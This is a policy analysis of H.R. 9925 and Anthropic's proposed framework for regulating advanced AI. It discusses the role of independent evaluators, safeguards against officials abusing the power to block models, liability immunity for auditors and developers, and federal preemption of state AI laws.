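H.R. 9925 would require an IVO to make more than technical judgements. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deliberate pandemic. Elected governments normally make such choices, and voters can't remove an evaluator who chooses badly.

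Although the IVO formally gives only an opinion and the Secretary of Commerce alone can stop a model, officials who lack the staff to check that opinion will usually adopt it. They would also find it politically difficult to leave a model on sale after a licensed expert had called it unacceptable.

Anthropic's framework could give private evaluators even more influence. One of its optional limits on the agency's discretion would bar the agency from basing remedies on its own assessment of risk. Under that limit, the agency could act on the fourth violation only if the developer or an independent evaluator had found significant risk. If the agency suspected that a reassuring report was wrong, it would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access.

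This limit is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's suggestion that a government body could eventually do the evaluations. If the government's evaluation counts as the required independent one, the agency can act on the government's own view of the risk despite the limit. If it doesn't count, government scientists could discover a serious danger and the agency might have no power to respond.

The evaluator should estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, with a range of uncertainty, and an accountable official should decide whether the benefits justify the risk. The official should publish the reasons. The evaluator would still strongly influence the decision, but voters would know which official was responsible for it.

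### Could a government misuse the power to block?

An official who can suspend a product worth billions can use the threat to extract favours. Under H.R. 9925, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order without an IVO's finding or the Under Secretary's agreement. Courts could not review the order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The White House's recent involvement in the government's own AI testing centre gives practical grounds for this concern.

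The bill limits the Secretary's power to issue orders. The Secretary must notify Congress of an order within three days, publish final orders and rescind an order once the imminent risk has passed. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a law, a government that wanted to stop a model might improvise with other powers that have fewer limits.

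Anthropic would let legislators choose among several safeguards. One would require the agency to sue for remedies instead of imposing them itself. The agency could still take temporary measures against imminent risks, but these would end unless a court upheld them. Another safeguard would limit the agency to acting on the four violations. The agency should also treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a fast judicial review. Requiring the agency to sue protects best against abuse, because a judge hears the developer before any lasting remedy takes effect. It is also the slowest safeguard, so the temporary measures are essential.

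Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. A Secretary who favours one company could ignore an IVO's warning about it. Anthropic's rule on equal treatment covers this in principle, but courts generally find it easier to cancel an order than to make an agency issue one. H.R. 9925 doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act on an IVO's referral. Requiring a written answer to each referral within ten days, with a copy to Congress, would be an easy improvement.

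### Should a clean audit protect a developer in court?

A developer that passes a demanding audit has some claim to have been careful. If the law protected such developers from lawsuits, more developers might accept thorough audits and speak openly to their evaluators. They could also predict their legal costs better, which would matter most to smaller companies.

But evaluators miss things, often because the developer didn't show them everything. If a clean report could save a company billions in damages, a lenient evaluator would also be far more valuable to that company. Anthropic opposes this kind of protection from liability, although it would benefit from it. Under its framework, compliance with federal rules would give no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law.

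H.R. 9925 as introduced contains no liability shield for developers that pass an assessment, but it keeps the June discussion draft's immunity for licensed IVOs. The only exception is for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, and an IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct. Claimants also couldn't demand an IVO's internal documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

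After a catastrophe, victims could therefore sue the developer but almost never the IVO. If the losses came to $100 billion and the developer could pay only $20 billion, victims would have to bear the other $80 billion unless public money covered it. A small evaluator couldn't cover the difference, but a large professional services firm might pay part of it. Limited liability for ordinary mistakes, backed by compulsory insurance, would preserve more of the IVO's incentive to be careful.

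Courts can treat an audit as evidence without letting it rule out liability. A thorough audit that found no problems would support a developer's claim that it took care, while ignoring an adverse finding would count against the developer. In the biological example, the developer's written disagreement could become the most important document in a later trial. Knowing this would give the developer a reason to take the finding seriously even where no regulator could impose a fine.

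### Federal and state law

The sponsors of H.R. 9925 want uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI models are used across state lines, and one good audit is more useful than several rushed ones. National standards would also let evaluators, who are scarce, spend less time on duplicate paperwork.

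Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, whereas DLA Piper sees them as an emerging national standard because they are so similar. The differences are real but manageable. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, so it can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. The case for calling the laws a patchwork would be stronger if several more states required audits with conflicting rules.

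The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would block state laws with no end date, but only those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

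Anthropic would accept preemption only if federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the specific functions Congress chose to take over. This test is reasonable, and H.R. 9925 only partly meets it. Its IVO assessments and emergency orders go far beyond anything in Illinois. But the largest developers wouldn't need an IVO until at least a year after the first licensed IVO had capacity, and the government might not license any for some time.

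The bill also bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. If "new" covers only duties that states create after the bill becomes law, Illinois could keep enforcing its audit requirement. But the word could also cover any duty beyond the federal ones, and Illinois might then have to stop enforcing its requirement immediately, a year before the federal audit duty began. In that case, if Congress passed the bill in January 2028, the United States might have no law requiring an outside audit until January 2029. Congress could avoid this by keeping state audit duties in force for each developer until that developer has completed its first federal audit.
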